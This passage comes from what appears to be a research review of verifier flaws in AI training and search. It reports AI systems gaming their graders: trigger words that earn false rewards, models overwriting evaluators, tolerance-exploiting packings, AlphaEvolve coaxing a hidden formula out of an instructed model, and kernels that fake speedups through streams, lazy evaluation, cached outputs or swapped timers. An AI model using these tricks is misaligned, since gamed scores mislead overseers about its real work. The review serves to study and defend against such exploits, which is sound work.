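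A trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it and trained almost normally, with a slight delay. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that measure uses only true rewards, so it does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a made-up answer with the trigger earns about 0.5 on average, and arithmetic earns more than that once the model is right more than half the time. When the trigger works 80% of the time, arithmetic takes much longer to become the better option. This fits the Qwen result at 80%, where the model headed towards collapse, began to recover after about 100 steps and ended below normal accuracy.

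The initial error rate does not predict these outcomes well. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the verifier that accepts nearly correct answers, keeping only one side of the true value. The narrower verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors seem to teach the model to overestimate or underestimate, whereas errors on both sides leave the correct value in the middle of the accepted range.

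Systematic false negatives did much less damage than systematic false positives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so it rejected almost all correct answers at the start. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then improved at arithmetic after a delay. A model can recover this way only if it can give the same answer in a form the verifier accepts. If a verifier rejected every answer to a class of questions, the model could not learn from those questions.

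Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the flawed verifier with a correct one at regular intervals. Using the correct verifier once every ten steps was mostly enough to make training delayed instead of plateauing. With "python" as the trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, but using the correct verifier every second step prevented the collapse. In most cases, the model learned to keep the trigger in its responses alongside correct reasoning.

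### Leaky tests that inflated the score

The triggers in these experiments were artificial, but Zhang studied errors that already existed in MBPP's programming tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses before collecting the data. One group of models trained on the roughly three original tests per task and another on the many extra tests from MBPP+. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds each.

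The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the other group. On 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, scored by extra tests, they ended only 0.20 points behind, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. Zhang had decided in advance to accept any gap below 1.5 points. That margin is generous, because training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by less on the others. A gap of 0.74 points could still be a quarter or more of the benefit of training, so the study is stronger evidence against large damage than against any damage.

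The share of rewarded programs that were false positives barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Zhang repeated the design with two other small models, and the share did not grow in either. New 800-step runs with the same two models also showed no growth, although for one model they could easily have missed a modest rise.

Some of the apparent inflation came from the stricter tests. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48% were verifiably wrong, with a wide interval of 36% to 61% because the cases cluster in a few tasks. The others included correct programs that a faulty extra test rejected, programs that failed on inputs the task did not allow, and programs that ran out of time. A stricter verifier can therefore introduce false negatives while it removes false positives, and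 someone has to inspect the disagreements to tell them apart.

Zhang also showed that a small audit could locate weak tests before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang took the programs that passed the original tests and calculated what share failed the extra ones. Tasks with a higher share tended to reward more false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). On the 77 tasks that the audit flagged, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the other 173. The audit could still miss weak tests because 16 programs are a small sample, and programs written during training exposed weaknesses in 74 tasks that it had not flagged.

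A few tasks produced most of the false positives, and Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false positives. This estimate is based only on where the false positives fell, so it does not show that a model trained on the repaired suites would write better programs. Some of those 18 tasks need repairs to the extra tests instead of the original ones.

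### Why one flaw ruins the policy and another inflates its score

Zhang's false positives and Egashira and colleagues' triggers are both systematic. The difference in outcome probably comes from how widely the policy can reuse each error. The word "python" earned a reward on all 32,000 questions, so every question reinforced the same habit. But a wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless for the next. The policy did not settle on one wrong answer within a task either. In the task with the largest persistent source of false positives, all 55 programs that Zhang verified as wrong were different.

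Despite the false rewards, the models could still earn more reward by getting better at the tasks. A program has to do much of the task correctly to pass even three tests, whereas a model can make up a number without doing any arithmetic. The audit found no leak in about two thirds of the tasks, so honest work remained the main way to earn reward. The training score was too high because it counted wrong programs as successes. Scoring the model on new tasks with better tests removed that error.

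This is less reassuring for a search like TTT-Discover, which trains on a single problem. A flaw specific to that problem's verifier can reward the same behaviour in all 25,600 rollouts, as a trigger word would. Zhang did not test this case, and the study's results come from small models, short runs and easy tasks, so they are little guide to it. Legitimate reward may also be scarcer in such a search, since improving on a strong solution is hard by design.

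Reward hacking seems more likely when honest solutions earn little reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts to do so failed and it went back to honest solutions, but later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest rewards were scarce. One model, Phi-4-mini, eventually hacked in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of its programming problems.

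### The pattern across 58 studies

Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. Across its 58 studies, random errors mostly slowed learning, while false positives that the policy could learn to trigger caused plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy could not trigger lowered accuracy gradually or had little effect. Besides artificial trigger words, models also exploited language-model judges that accepted empty answers and a logic checker that they could satisfy without working out the underlying rule.

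Whether a policy finds a flaw also depends on its earlier training. In one study, the policy could overwrite the program that tested its code, and only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers then trained six models on examples from another model, 1.2% of which contained hacks, before starting reinforcement learning. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. A flaw that doesn't affect one model's training may therefore derail another's, even with the same verifier and tasks.

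Many studies support the general pattern, but they cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results came from a single run or a single policy-judge pair.

Relying on Qwen is a particular problem because at least one Qwen model can improve even with meaningless rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, so J was zero. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, while Llama models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the model had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers attribute the gains to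 the training algorithm, which may amplify habits the model already had, and the dispute is unresolved. So if a Qwen model does well on an old benchmark despite being trained with a bad verifier, the reason may be what it knew before training.

Gupta and Joshi also found no studies that examined verifier errors during the training of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The survey's evidence on agents comes from audits of the graders used to score them. These audits show that the graders have flaws, but not what a policy would learn from those flaws.

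### Whether models look for flaws

In the trigger experiments, the models produced a word by chance, earned a reward and then produced it more often, without needing to know anything about the verifier. A model that reasons about how its grader works could find flaws it would never reach by chance, so fewer flaws would be safe to leave in place.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a related behaviour called reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader in some way and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. According to OpenAI, several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward at some point in training. A model can use such reasoning to work out an unclear task, so the reasoning is not in itself hacking, but it makes deliberate exploitation possible.

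According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic reported in August 2026 that they had trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, to test how flawed tasks affect a large model. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, cheated on many benchmarks. It also hacked in a simulation of the conditions under which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

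Outside such tasks, the model behaved like the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things when they told it that they would grade the task and made a grader clearly visible. The habit had spread from the flawed training tasks to other graded tasks, but not to everyday requests. In a 2025 experiment, by contrast, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became malicious in general.

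Astral Codex Ten presents the result as potentially good news, because it suggests that the damage from flawed training tasks may be limited to similar tasks. An open-ended search would still be at risk, because it too is a graded task with a visible score. The blog also gives only examples, so it does not establish how often the model cheated or which flaws in the training environments taught it to cheat.

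Hacking rates for released models vary widely. The AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models, on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often a model exploits weaknesses in a task's objective or scoring instead of completing the task. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%.

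*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article on the South African news site iAfrica based on TechCrunch's reporting, gives more of the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, hacking in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest figure differs slightly from Gray Swan's own, and the two accounts name different versions of Astra.

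The test has only 25 scenarios, so a difference of a few points between two models could come from just one or two of them. The difference between 4% and 60% is much harder to explain that way. Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, but it says it pays for the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control.

Rates from different tests are not comparable. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 earlier models tasks with tools and opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that score the work. Hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and varied sharply with how developers had trained the models after pretraining. A rate of 0% on one set of tasks does not mean that a model never hacks. Neither comparison can separate a model's tendency to look for flaws from its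 ability to find them.

Even the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison would be high for a large search. If a model hacked in 0.8% of its attempts, a run of 25,600 rollouts would contain about 200 hacked candidates, or about four in every batch of 512. The actual number would depend on the problem and its verifier, but even one successful hack can misdirect a search that trains on its highest-scoring candidates.

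## Mathematical constructions: tolerances and incomplete checks

Mathematical constructions are easier to recheck than most search results, because each one is an explicit object, such as a list of coordinates or a set of integers. During the search, though, the verifier usually works with rounded numbers and checks only finitely many points. It can therefore accept an object that violates the real constraint slightly everywhere, or badly at points it doesn't check. If such objects score better than valid ones, a search that keeps the highest scores will tend to return them.

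### Why verifiers have tolerances

One standard test for AI search systems is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The verifier checks that each circle lies inside the square, which is true if its radius is no larger than any of x, 1 − x, y and 1 − y, where (x, y) is its centre. It also checks that no two circles overlap, which is true if their centres are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii. If every check passes, the score is the sum of the radii.

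In a good packing many circles touch, and rounding makes exact contact hard to test. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and in this arithmetic 0.1 + 0.2 is larger than 0.3 by about 6 × 10^−17. If circles of radius 0.1 and 0.2 have centres 0.3 apart, a verifier without a tolerance will reject them for overlapping, although they only touch. A tolerance removes this false negative. Several verifiers for this problem use a tolerance of one millionth, which is more than ten billion times the rounding error in the example. A search can use almost all of that tolerance to raise its score by making circles overlap slightly.

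A search can find the tolerance by reading the scoring code instead of by trial and error. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the scoring code for a classic puzzle about how far a stack of blocks can lean over the edge of a table. The language model worked out how a constant called FLOAT_TOLERANCE entered each condition and wrote a program that placed every block exactly twice the tolerance inside the theoretical limit. The tolerance made the decisive condition stricter than the real one, so the stack was valid. If a tolerance loosened a condition, the same reasoning would produce a candidate that slightly violated the real one.

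### Gaps in a grid

A tolerance at least limits how far a candidate can break a constraint. A check at finitely many points may set no limit at all. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the verifier evaluates it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = (x − 0.45)² − 0.001

passes. Its smallest value on the grid is 0.0015, at 0.4 and 0.5. Yet f(0.45) is −0.001, and the function is negative from about 0.418 to 0.482.

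A finer grid, with points every 0.05, includes 0.45 and so catches this function. But it misses (x − 0.475)² − 0.0003, which is positive at every grid point and negative at 0.475. As long as the grid stays fixed, a search can move the dip into a gap between points.

To close the gap, the verifier needs a limit on how fast the function can change. On this interval the slope of f is never steeper than 1.1, and no point is more than 0.05 from the grid, so the function can fall at most 0.055 below the nearest grid value. A verifier that requires grid values above 0.055 is therefore safe for every function with this slope limit. It also has false negatives, such as (x − 0.45)² + 0.01, which is positive everywhere but is rejected because its value at 0.4 is only 0.0125. With points every 0.01, the required margin drops to 0.0055 and this function passes, but the check takes ten times as many evaluations.

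Some finite checks can miss a real counterexample but cannot accept a false one. Georgiev and colleagues searched for a counterexample to a conjecture of Schmeisser, which states that if all of a polynomial's roots lie in the unit disc, every point in their convex hull is within distance 1 of a critical point, where the derivative is zero. Their verifier tested only selected points of the hull. A single point more than distance 1 from every critical point would refute the conjecture, so leaving other points untested could not create a false counterexample. The search found no counterexample.

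A verifier can also test too few problem sizes. In one problem, the goal is to find a set of N numbers modulo a prime p, with N about √p, that has few distinct sums and few distinct products. Known constructions keep the larger of the two counts to roughly N^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve produced sets that did slightly better. The scores were correct, but extrapolating from them would have suggested a lower exponent. Georgiev and colleagues analysed the sets and concluded that the advantage came from their small size and would become negligible as p grew.

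### Loopholes in the AlphaEvolve experiments

Georgiev and colleagues use "cheating phenomenon" for runs in which AlphaEvolve exploited a flaw in the problem's setup instead of solving the problem. They describe the flaws in individual problems and the resulting changes to the scoring.

The first case came from the first problem they tried, which concerns how a function f overlaps with shifted copies of itself. For each shift t between 0 and 1, one computes the integral of f(x)f(x + t). The aim is to make the smallest of these integrals as large as possible relative to the squared size of f. This ratio is provably at most 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the verifier estimated the integrals numerically. Every run eventually found a highly irregular function for which errors in the numerical integration produced an impossibly high score.

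The researchers did not rerun the problem. They write that they would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, a format that had worked on the related problems. This restriction helps because the integrals of a step function are finite sums. The overlap also changes linearly between shifts that are consecutive whole multiples of the step width, so its minimum must occur at one of those multiples or at an end of the range. A verifier can therefore account for every shift with a finite number of evaluations. The search can only approximate a smooth function under this restriction, although the approximation can be very close with enough steps.

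The second case concerns how few triangles a large graph can have if it contains a given share of all possible edges. The answer is a curve of minimum triangle density against edge density, which Razborov had already determined exactly. AlphaEvolve had to return 100 graph-like objects, each giving one point on or above the curve. The verifier joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

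The area soon fell below the area under Razborov's curve, which is impossible for a valid answer. The curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc runs below it. Every point was valid, so the error came only from the lines between them, and AlphaEvolve had placed the points where those lines cut off as much area as possible.

The new score relied on the fact that when edge density rises, the minimum triangle density cannot fall and can rise by at most three times as much. From each point, the researchers drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. This area always contains the whole area under the true curve, so no choice of points can push the score below the optimum. With the new score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve. The researchers noticed the error in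 the earlier score quickly because they knew the answer. On an open problem, they could have mistaken the flawed score for a record.

The third loophole came from a language model's replies rather than from numerical precision. In a guessing game, programs written by AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden function. They earned 1,000 units for a correct guess, and lost 1 unit each time they evaluated the function at a point and 10 each time they questioned a language model that had access to the function. Scoring one program took hundreds of questions, so the researchers had to use a very cheap model. They instructed it never to reveal the function, but some phrasings led it to repeat the formula, and the best programs became those that extracted the formula fastest. The researchers then accepted only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model still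 often gave wrong answers.

For other problems they anticipated the loophole. One problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders can meet extremely far away, where rounding errors are large, so they required all contacts to lie within a cube of side 100. In a problem about points with no large convex polygon among them, they gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement with two points too close together or three almost in line. Such rules are sensible, but they can also reject valid answers. If the only solution had two points very close together, the second verifier would have rejected it.

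### Twenty-six circles and one millionth

On the circle-packing problem, we can calculate exactly how much a tolerance can add to the sum of the radii. *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a packing that needs no tolerance. Its radii sum to 2.635983085, to nine decimals, which agrees with the best packing listed on the packing-records website Packomania. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports a sum of 2.635999. The system of the same name coordinates several coding agents and found the packing for less than $11 in model costs.

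The second number is larger by about 0.000016, but the two were scored under different rules. Xin and colleagues state that their verifier allows a tolerance of one millionth for both the boundary and the overlaps. They took this style of verifier from OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and compared their result only with the best earlier AI result under the same tolerance.

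Let t be the tolerance and S the sum of the radii of a strictly valid packing. Two steps turn this packing into one that uses the whole tolerance.

1. Stretch the layout, both positions and radii, by a factor of 1 + t about the centre of the square. No circles overlap, but the layout now fills a square of side 1 + t, so it sticks out by t/2 on each side.
2. Add t/2 to every radius. Two circles that touched now overlap by t, and a circle at the edge sticks out by t/2 + t/2 = t.

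The verifier accepts both violations. The new sum is (1 + t)S + 26 · t/2, or

(1 + t)S + 13t.

With S = 2.635983085 and t = 0.000001, the stretch adds 0.0000026 and the larger radii add 0.0000130. The result is 2.6359987, which rounds to the sum EurekAgent reports, 2.635999.

The two steps also work in reverse. Subtracting t/2 from every radius and then shrinking the layout by a factor of 1 + t makes any packing that passes the loose check strictly valid. So no other use of the tolerance can gain more than these two steps, and the best loose score is exactly (1 + t) times the best strict score, plus 13t.

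The reverse steps, applied to EurekAgent's rounded score, guarantee a strictly valid packing with a sum between 2.6359829 and 2.6359839. Agarwal's sum, 2.6359831, lies inside this range, so six decimals are too few to show whether EurekAgent's packing is better. It is at least about as good as the best one known, which is impressive for $11.

ThetaEvolve, the earlier system by Wang and colleagues, scored 2.635986 under the same tolerance. The table compares the results. The third column shows the scores after a cruder repair that shrinks every radius by the full tolerance, and the last column shows them after the reverse steps above.

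| Packing | Reported sum | After shrinking every radius by one millionth | After reversing the two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, no tolerance | 2.635983 | Not needed | Not needed |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.635986 | 2.635960 | 2.635970 |
| EurekAgent | 2.635999 | 2.635973 | 2.635983 to 2.635984 |

Both repairs guarantee a minimum score. A packing whose largest violation is smaller than the tolerance needs less repair and keeps more of its score. ThetaEvolve's reported sum is 0.000003 above the strict record, about a fifth of the gain the tolerance allows, so its packing may have used only part of the tolerance. In that case, much of EurekAgent's 0.000013 lead over ThetaEvolve could come from using the same tolerance more fully rather than from a better arrangement of circles.

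If OpenEvolve's verifier had allowed a tolerance of one ten-millionth instead, the tolerance would have added only 0.0000016 to the score. Two scores for this problem are therefore comparable to the sixth decimal place only if their tolerances match or both have been converted to strict sums.

Xin and colleagues have released their code and results, so anyone can easily check whether their packing sets a strict record. The check involves reading the coordinates at full precision, finding the largest overlap and protrusion, repairing the packing and adding up the radii exactly. A sum above 2.635983084918 would be a strict record. Otherwise, the score of 2.635999 would still be correct under its stated tolerance, but the packing would not improve on the known one. Comparing the coordinates would also show whether the two layouts are the same, but not whether either is the best possible.

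To prevent cheating, EurekAgent's designers kept the verifier outside the agents' workspace. Agents could submit packings and see scores but could not read or change the verifier's code. This protects against tampering, but it does not stop agents from exploiting a tolerance, because a packing that uses the tolerance follows the verifier's rules.

An improvement in the seventh decimal is a legitimate record but weak evidence of a new idea. Georgiev and colleagues say that further gains on this problem depend largely on the amount of computing used, and a brief extra run of AlphaEvolve was enough to beat two published refinements of its earlier packing.

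### Exact arithmetic and intervals

Agarwal's packing comes with a certificate, a file that lists each circle's centre and radius to 50 decimal places. The checking program treats each decimal as an exact fraction. There are 4 × 26 = 104 conditions for the boundary and 325 for the pairs, or 429 in all. For each pair, the program tests whether

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² − (r₁ + r₂)² ≥ 0.

Comparing squared distances avoids the square root in the distance formula, which would usually produce an irrational number. The remaining steps are addition, subtraction and multiplication of fractions, which a computer can do without rounding, so the check needs no tolerance. A sceptic can write a new program for the check in a few lines.

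Exact arithmetic can limit what a search can find. In a problem about points and lines, the score is the number of times a point lies on a line, which floating-point arithmetic cannot determine reliably. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. They note that some arrangements of points and lines cannot exist on such a grid, so this search could not have found them.

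Interval arithmetic is more suitable for conditions that must hold at infinitely many points, or that involve functions such as the tangent. It replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. For example, if x covers the whole range from 0.4 to 0.5 in the valid function from the grid example, (x − 0.45)² + 0.01, then x − 0.45 lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and its square between 0 and 0.0025. The function therefore lies between 0.01 and 0.0125, so this one calculation proves that it is positive at every point in the range.

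Interval bounds can also be too wide. The same function, written as x² − 0.9x + 0.2125, gives a range from −0.0775 to 0.1025, because the method treats the two occurrences of x as independent. A verifier that required a positive lower bound would wrongly reject the function. Splitting the range of x into ten equal pieces and checking each one fixes this, because the lower bound is then at least 0.001 on every piece. An interval check may therefore fail only because the pieces are too large.

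### When shrinking is not enough

Shrinking works for the circles because their radii can vary, so a slightly invalid packing is always close to a valid one with a slightly lower score. Many problems lack this freedom, including the kissing number problem, which asks for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known lower bound in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Because the spheres' size is fixed, shrinking them cannot repair an arrangement of 593 that overlaps slightly, and the next lower score, 592, only ties the old record.

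The verifier for this problem added up the overlaps between all pairs of spheres. Georgiev and colleagues accepted an arrangement only when the total was below about 10^−20, which was small enough to prove that an exact solution exists. The bound of 593 is valid because of this proof, since a small total alone is not sufficient.

A spherical design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. AlphaEvolve found sets for degrees 19 and 21 that improved on published ones, with errors below 10^−8. The researchers describe these sets as high-precision candidates and left the proof of an exact solution for later. Such a proof could use interval arithmetic to show that a suitable function maps a tiny box around the candidate into itself, which would guarantee an exact solution inside the box. Until somebody does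 this, the improvement is likely but unproven.

In the touching cylinders problem, the size of the error was informative. The score was the sum, over all pairs of cylinders, of the squared difference between the distance separating their axes and the required distance of 2. For seven cylinders, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, AlphaEvolve reached about 10^−23. For eight, an open case, it never got below 0.003. This is a typical miss of about a hundredth of a cylinder's radius, so a verifier with a tolerance of a few hundredths might have accepted the result as a solution to the open case. Georgiev and colleagues took the remaining error as a hint that seven is the maximum.

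### Upper bounds as an alarm

A score above a proven limit reveals a verifier error without any inspection of the candidate. The 26 circles fit in a square of area 1 without overlapping, so π times the sum of their squared radii is at most 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the sum of their radii is then at most √(26/π), or about 2.877.

Agarwal lowers this limit to 2.71692. The proof divides the square into 26 convex polygons, each containing one circle. A polygon with m sides around a circle of radius r has an area of at least m · tan(π/m) · r², which is more than the circle's area because the circle doesn't fill the corners. The unfilled area shrinks as the number of sides grows, but Euler's formula for planar graphs limits the total number of sides to fewer than 154, or under six per polygon on average, so some unfilled area is unavoidable. A program checks the remaining numerical inequalities using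 interval arithmetic.

Any score clearly above 2.717 must therefore come from a faulty verifier. The limit is 3% above the best known packing, a gap about 5,000 times as large as the contribution of EurekAgent's tolerance. Checking scores against it would reveal a verifier that ignored overlaps between large circles, but not errors in the sixth decimal place. Anyone can rerun the paper's 429 comparisons, but checking the upper bound requires following, step by step, a longer geometric argument by a single author.

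An alarm of this kind should use only proven limits. Mathematicians once conjectured that π/2, about 1.5708, was the best possible value for one autocorrelation inequality, where lower is better. A step function with ten steps beats that value, and AlphaEvolve has since reached 1.5032. A verifier that used π/2 as its limit would have rejected these improvements.

### A loose score for the search, a strict one for the claim

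Researchers sometimes search with loose checks even when strict ones are available, partly because loose checks are faster. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues experimented with a fast verifier in floating-point arithmetic, which they call leaky, and a slower but more reliable one in rational arithmetic.

The other reason is that a strict verdict gives the search little information about how to improve. The best known packing of 26 circles has 78 contacts. If a small random change were equally likely to open or close each contact, independently of the others, only about one change in 3 × 10^23 would leave no overlap. A verifier that gives zero to every invalid packing would therefore give the same score to nearly all neighbours of a good packing, including those that a tiny correction would turn into a record. In the cylinder problem, the researchers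 used a score based on distances, which changes gradually as the cylinders move, instead of the more obvious one, which counts touching pairs and gives minus infinity to an illegal arrangement. They found that this made the search faster and more successful.

A gradual score can avoid rewarding invalid candidates. When AlphaEvolve packed hexagons and cubes, the researchers penalized overlaps steeply enough that no arrangement with overlaps could be a local optimum. In other problems, the verifier repaired the candidate before scoring it, for example by moving points outside the allowed region onto its boundary. Repair would work well for the 26 circles too. Once the centres are fixed, finding the largest valid radii is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The search could then propose only the centres, and every scored packing would be valid up to rounding.

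When a search has to use a loose score, it may discard the best valid solution before a strict check at the end. Suppose it finds two packings, one strictly valid with a sum of 2.635983, and one that uses the full tolerance of one millionth and scores 2.635990. Repairing the second lowers its sum to about 2.635974, but the loose score ranks it first. If the search keeps only the top scorer, it discards the better packing before the strict check. It is safer to compute the strict score of each new top scorer during the search and store the best packing by each score. The top scorer rarely changes, so even a slow exact check adds little to the total running time.

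The final claim can use the value from a strict check, even if it is lower than the estimate. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, the goal is to find the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Georgiev and colleagues found that standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of intersections. They instead represented the object as many small cells and counted only those they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimate the volume of AlphaEvolve's object at 1.84 but claim only a rigorous lower bound of 1.81, which still exceeds their estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for the two earlier candidates.

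## Faster programs: errors in timing and correctness tests

A verifier can check a mathematical construction from its coordinates, but to check a faster program it has to run the program, compare its output with a correct output and time it, often within a single process. The program can therefore interfere with its own test, and a wrong program can pass if the test is too easy.

### How KernelBench checks and times a program

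A graphics processor, or GPU, carries out thousands of calculations in parallel, and a kernel is a function written to run this way. PyTorch, the software library used in most AI research, includes kernels for common operations such as multiplying matrices. A specialist can often write a faster kernel for one task, usually in Nvidia's programming language, CUDA. For example, fusing several operations into one kernel saves time because intermediate results no longer travel to the GPU's main memory and back.

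KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford, tests whether language models can do this work. Its first version had 250 tasks, from single operations to complete neural networks. Each task comes with a reference program in PyTorch, and the model must write a faster replacement. The verifier runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares their outputs number by number, with a tolerance for rounding. If the outputs agree, it divides the reference program's running time by the new program's to get the speedup.

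Many of the original tasks finished in microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel made up much of the measured time. If launching takes 10 of 13 microseconds, a kernel that does the calculation twice as fast still takes 11.5 microseconds, an overall speedup of only 1.13 times. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, enlarged these tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100. One of the simplest, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

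The lab also listed common ways models gained false speedups. It warned that new exploits appear after each fix, and researchers have since begun to automate the fixes.

### When a wrong program gives the right output

KernelBench's original code ran the reference program before the program under test. The reference output stayed in GPU memory, and the tested program could receive the same memory for its output. A program that computed only half of the result could then pass because the other half still held the reference's numbers. According to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, some kernels had passed without computing anything. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, fixed the problem by running the tested program first.

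Random inputs can also be too narrow to expose a wrong program. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so a program that simply returns its input would pass any test with only positive inputs. Inputs drawn from a standard bell curve include negative numbers but practically never a value above 10, so a program that mishandles large values would still pass. Drawing more inputs from the same curve hardly helps. KernelBench v0.1 therefore offers inputs from several distributions, although its tasks still use the bell curve by default.

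METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed KernelBench in 2025, and its filters removed 43 tasks. Some had outputs of around 0.01 or less, so small that a loose tolerance could hide a wrong answer. Others had the same answer for every input. Softmax, for example, turns n numbers into n positive numbers that sum to 1, so the mean of its outputs is always 1/n. A program that returns 1/n without reading its input is mathematically correct and very fast, but it is not evidence of the model's skill at writing kernels. The Stanford lab repaired such tasks and replaced the few it couldn't repair.

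Reduced precision is harder to classify. The 32-bit number format FP32 keeps about seven significant digits, and the faster 16-bit format FP16 keeps about three. In FP16, one third becomes 0.33325, an error of about 0.00008. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.01 accepts this error, and one with a tolerance of 0.00001 rejects it. If a task requires FP32 but the tolerance is loose, a program can calculate in FP16, convert the result to FP32 and pass. The verifier checks only that the output is close to the reference, which doesn't show that the program calculated with the required precision.

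A tighter tolerance would catch more incorrect programs, but it could also reject correct ones, whose results differ slightly because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) recommends deriving the tolerance from the number format, the operation and the accuracy that users need. A tolerance copied from the measured error of an existing program would reject any program with a slightly larger error, even one accurate enough for every practical use. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Nvidia, sets most tolerances by repeatedly running the reference program on random inputs and adding a 25% margin. This is practical for hundreds of tasks, but it may carry the risk that Veit describes.

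### Work outside the timed interval

A GPU takes its work from queues, called streams, while the main program keeps running. To time a kernel, KernelBench placed one marker in the main stream before the kernel and another after it, and measured the time between them. This works only if all the work happens on the main stream. If a program starts its calculation on a second stream, the timer can stop almost immediately, and the answer can still be ready when the verifier compares outputs. The fix is to make the main stream wait for all other streams before the second marker.

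A program can use lazy evaluation to delay its calculation until after the timer stops. It returns an object that looks like a result but only stores the inputs, and the calculation starts when the verifier compares that object with the reference output. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training a model to write faster kernels, credits GitHub users with detecting this trick. The verifier had not checked that the returned object contained finished numbers, so the researchers changed it to accept only ordinary PyTorch arrays with memory allocated on the correct device.

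Running times vary, so a verifier times each program over many runs. If every run uses the same input, a program can calculate the answer once, store it and return the stored copy in every later run. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes coding agents whose programs could do this, and the reported speedups sometimes exceeded 1,000x. The agents could read the entire project, including the code that tested their programs.

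Some programs recognise a repeated input by its address in memory. SOL-ExecBench therefore copies the inputs to a new address before every timed run. It also clears the GPU's cache, a small, fast memory, because leftover data there would speed up the next run. To catch programs that calculate correctly only once, it repeats the correctness check with new random inputs.

A submission can also replace the function that reports elapsed time with one that returns a tiny number, because Python lets programs replace functions while they run. To detect this, SOL-ExecBench compares the memory addresses of critical functions before and after each run. It also runs every submission in its own process, which protects later submissions but would not by itself stop a program from changing the timer in its own process.

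Some faults combine several of these failures. CUDA graphs record a series of GPU operations so that a program can replay them with little overhead. In one submission that Lin and colleagues describe, the kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty. The first run still filled the output memory with the right answer, but every timed replay did nothing. A human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

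### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

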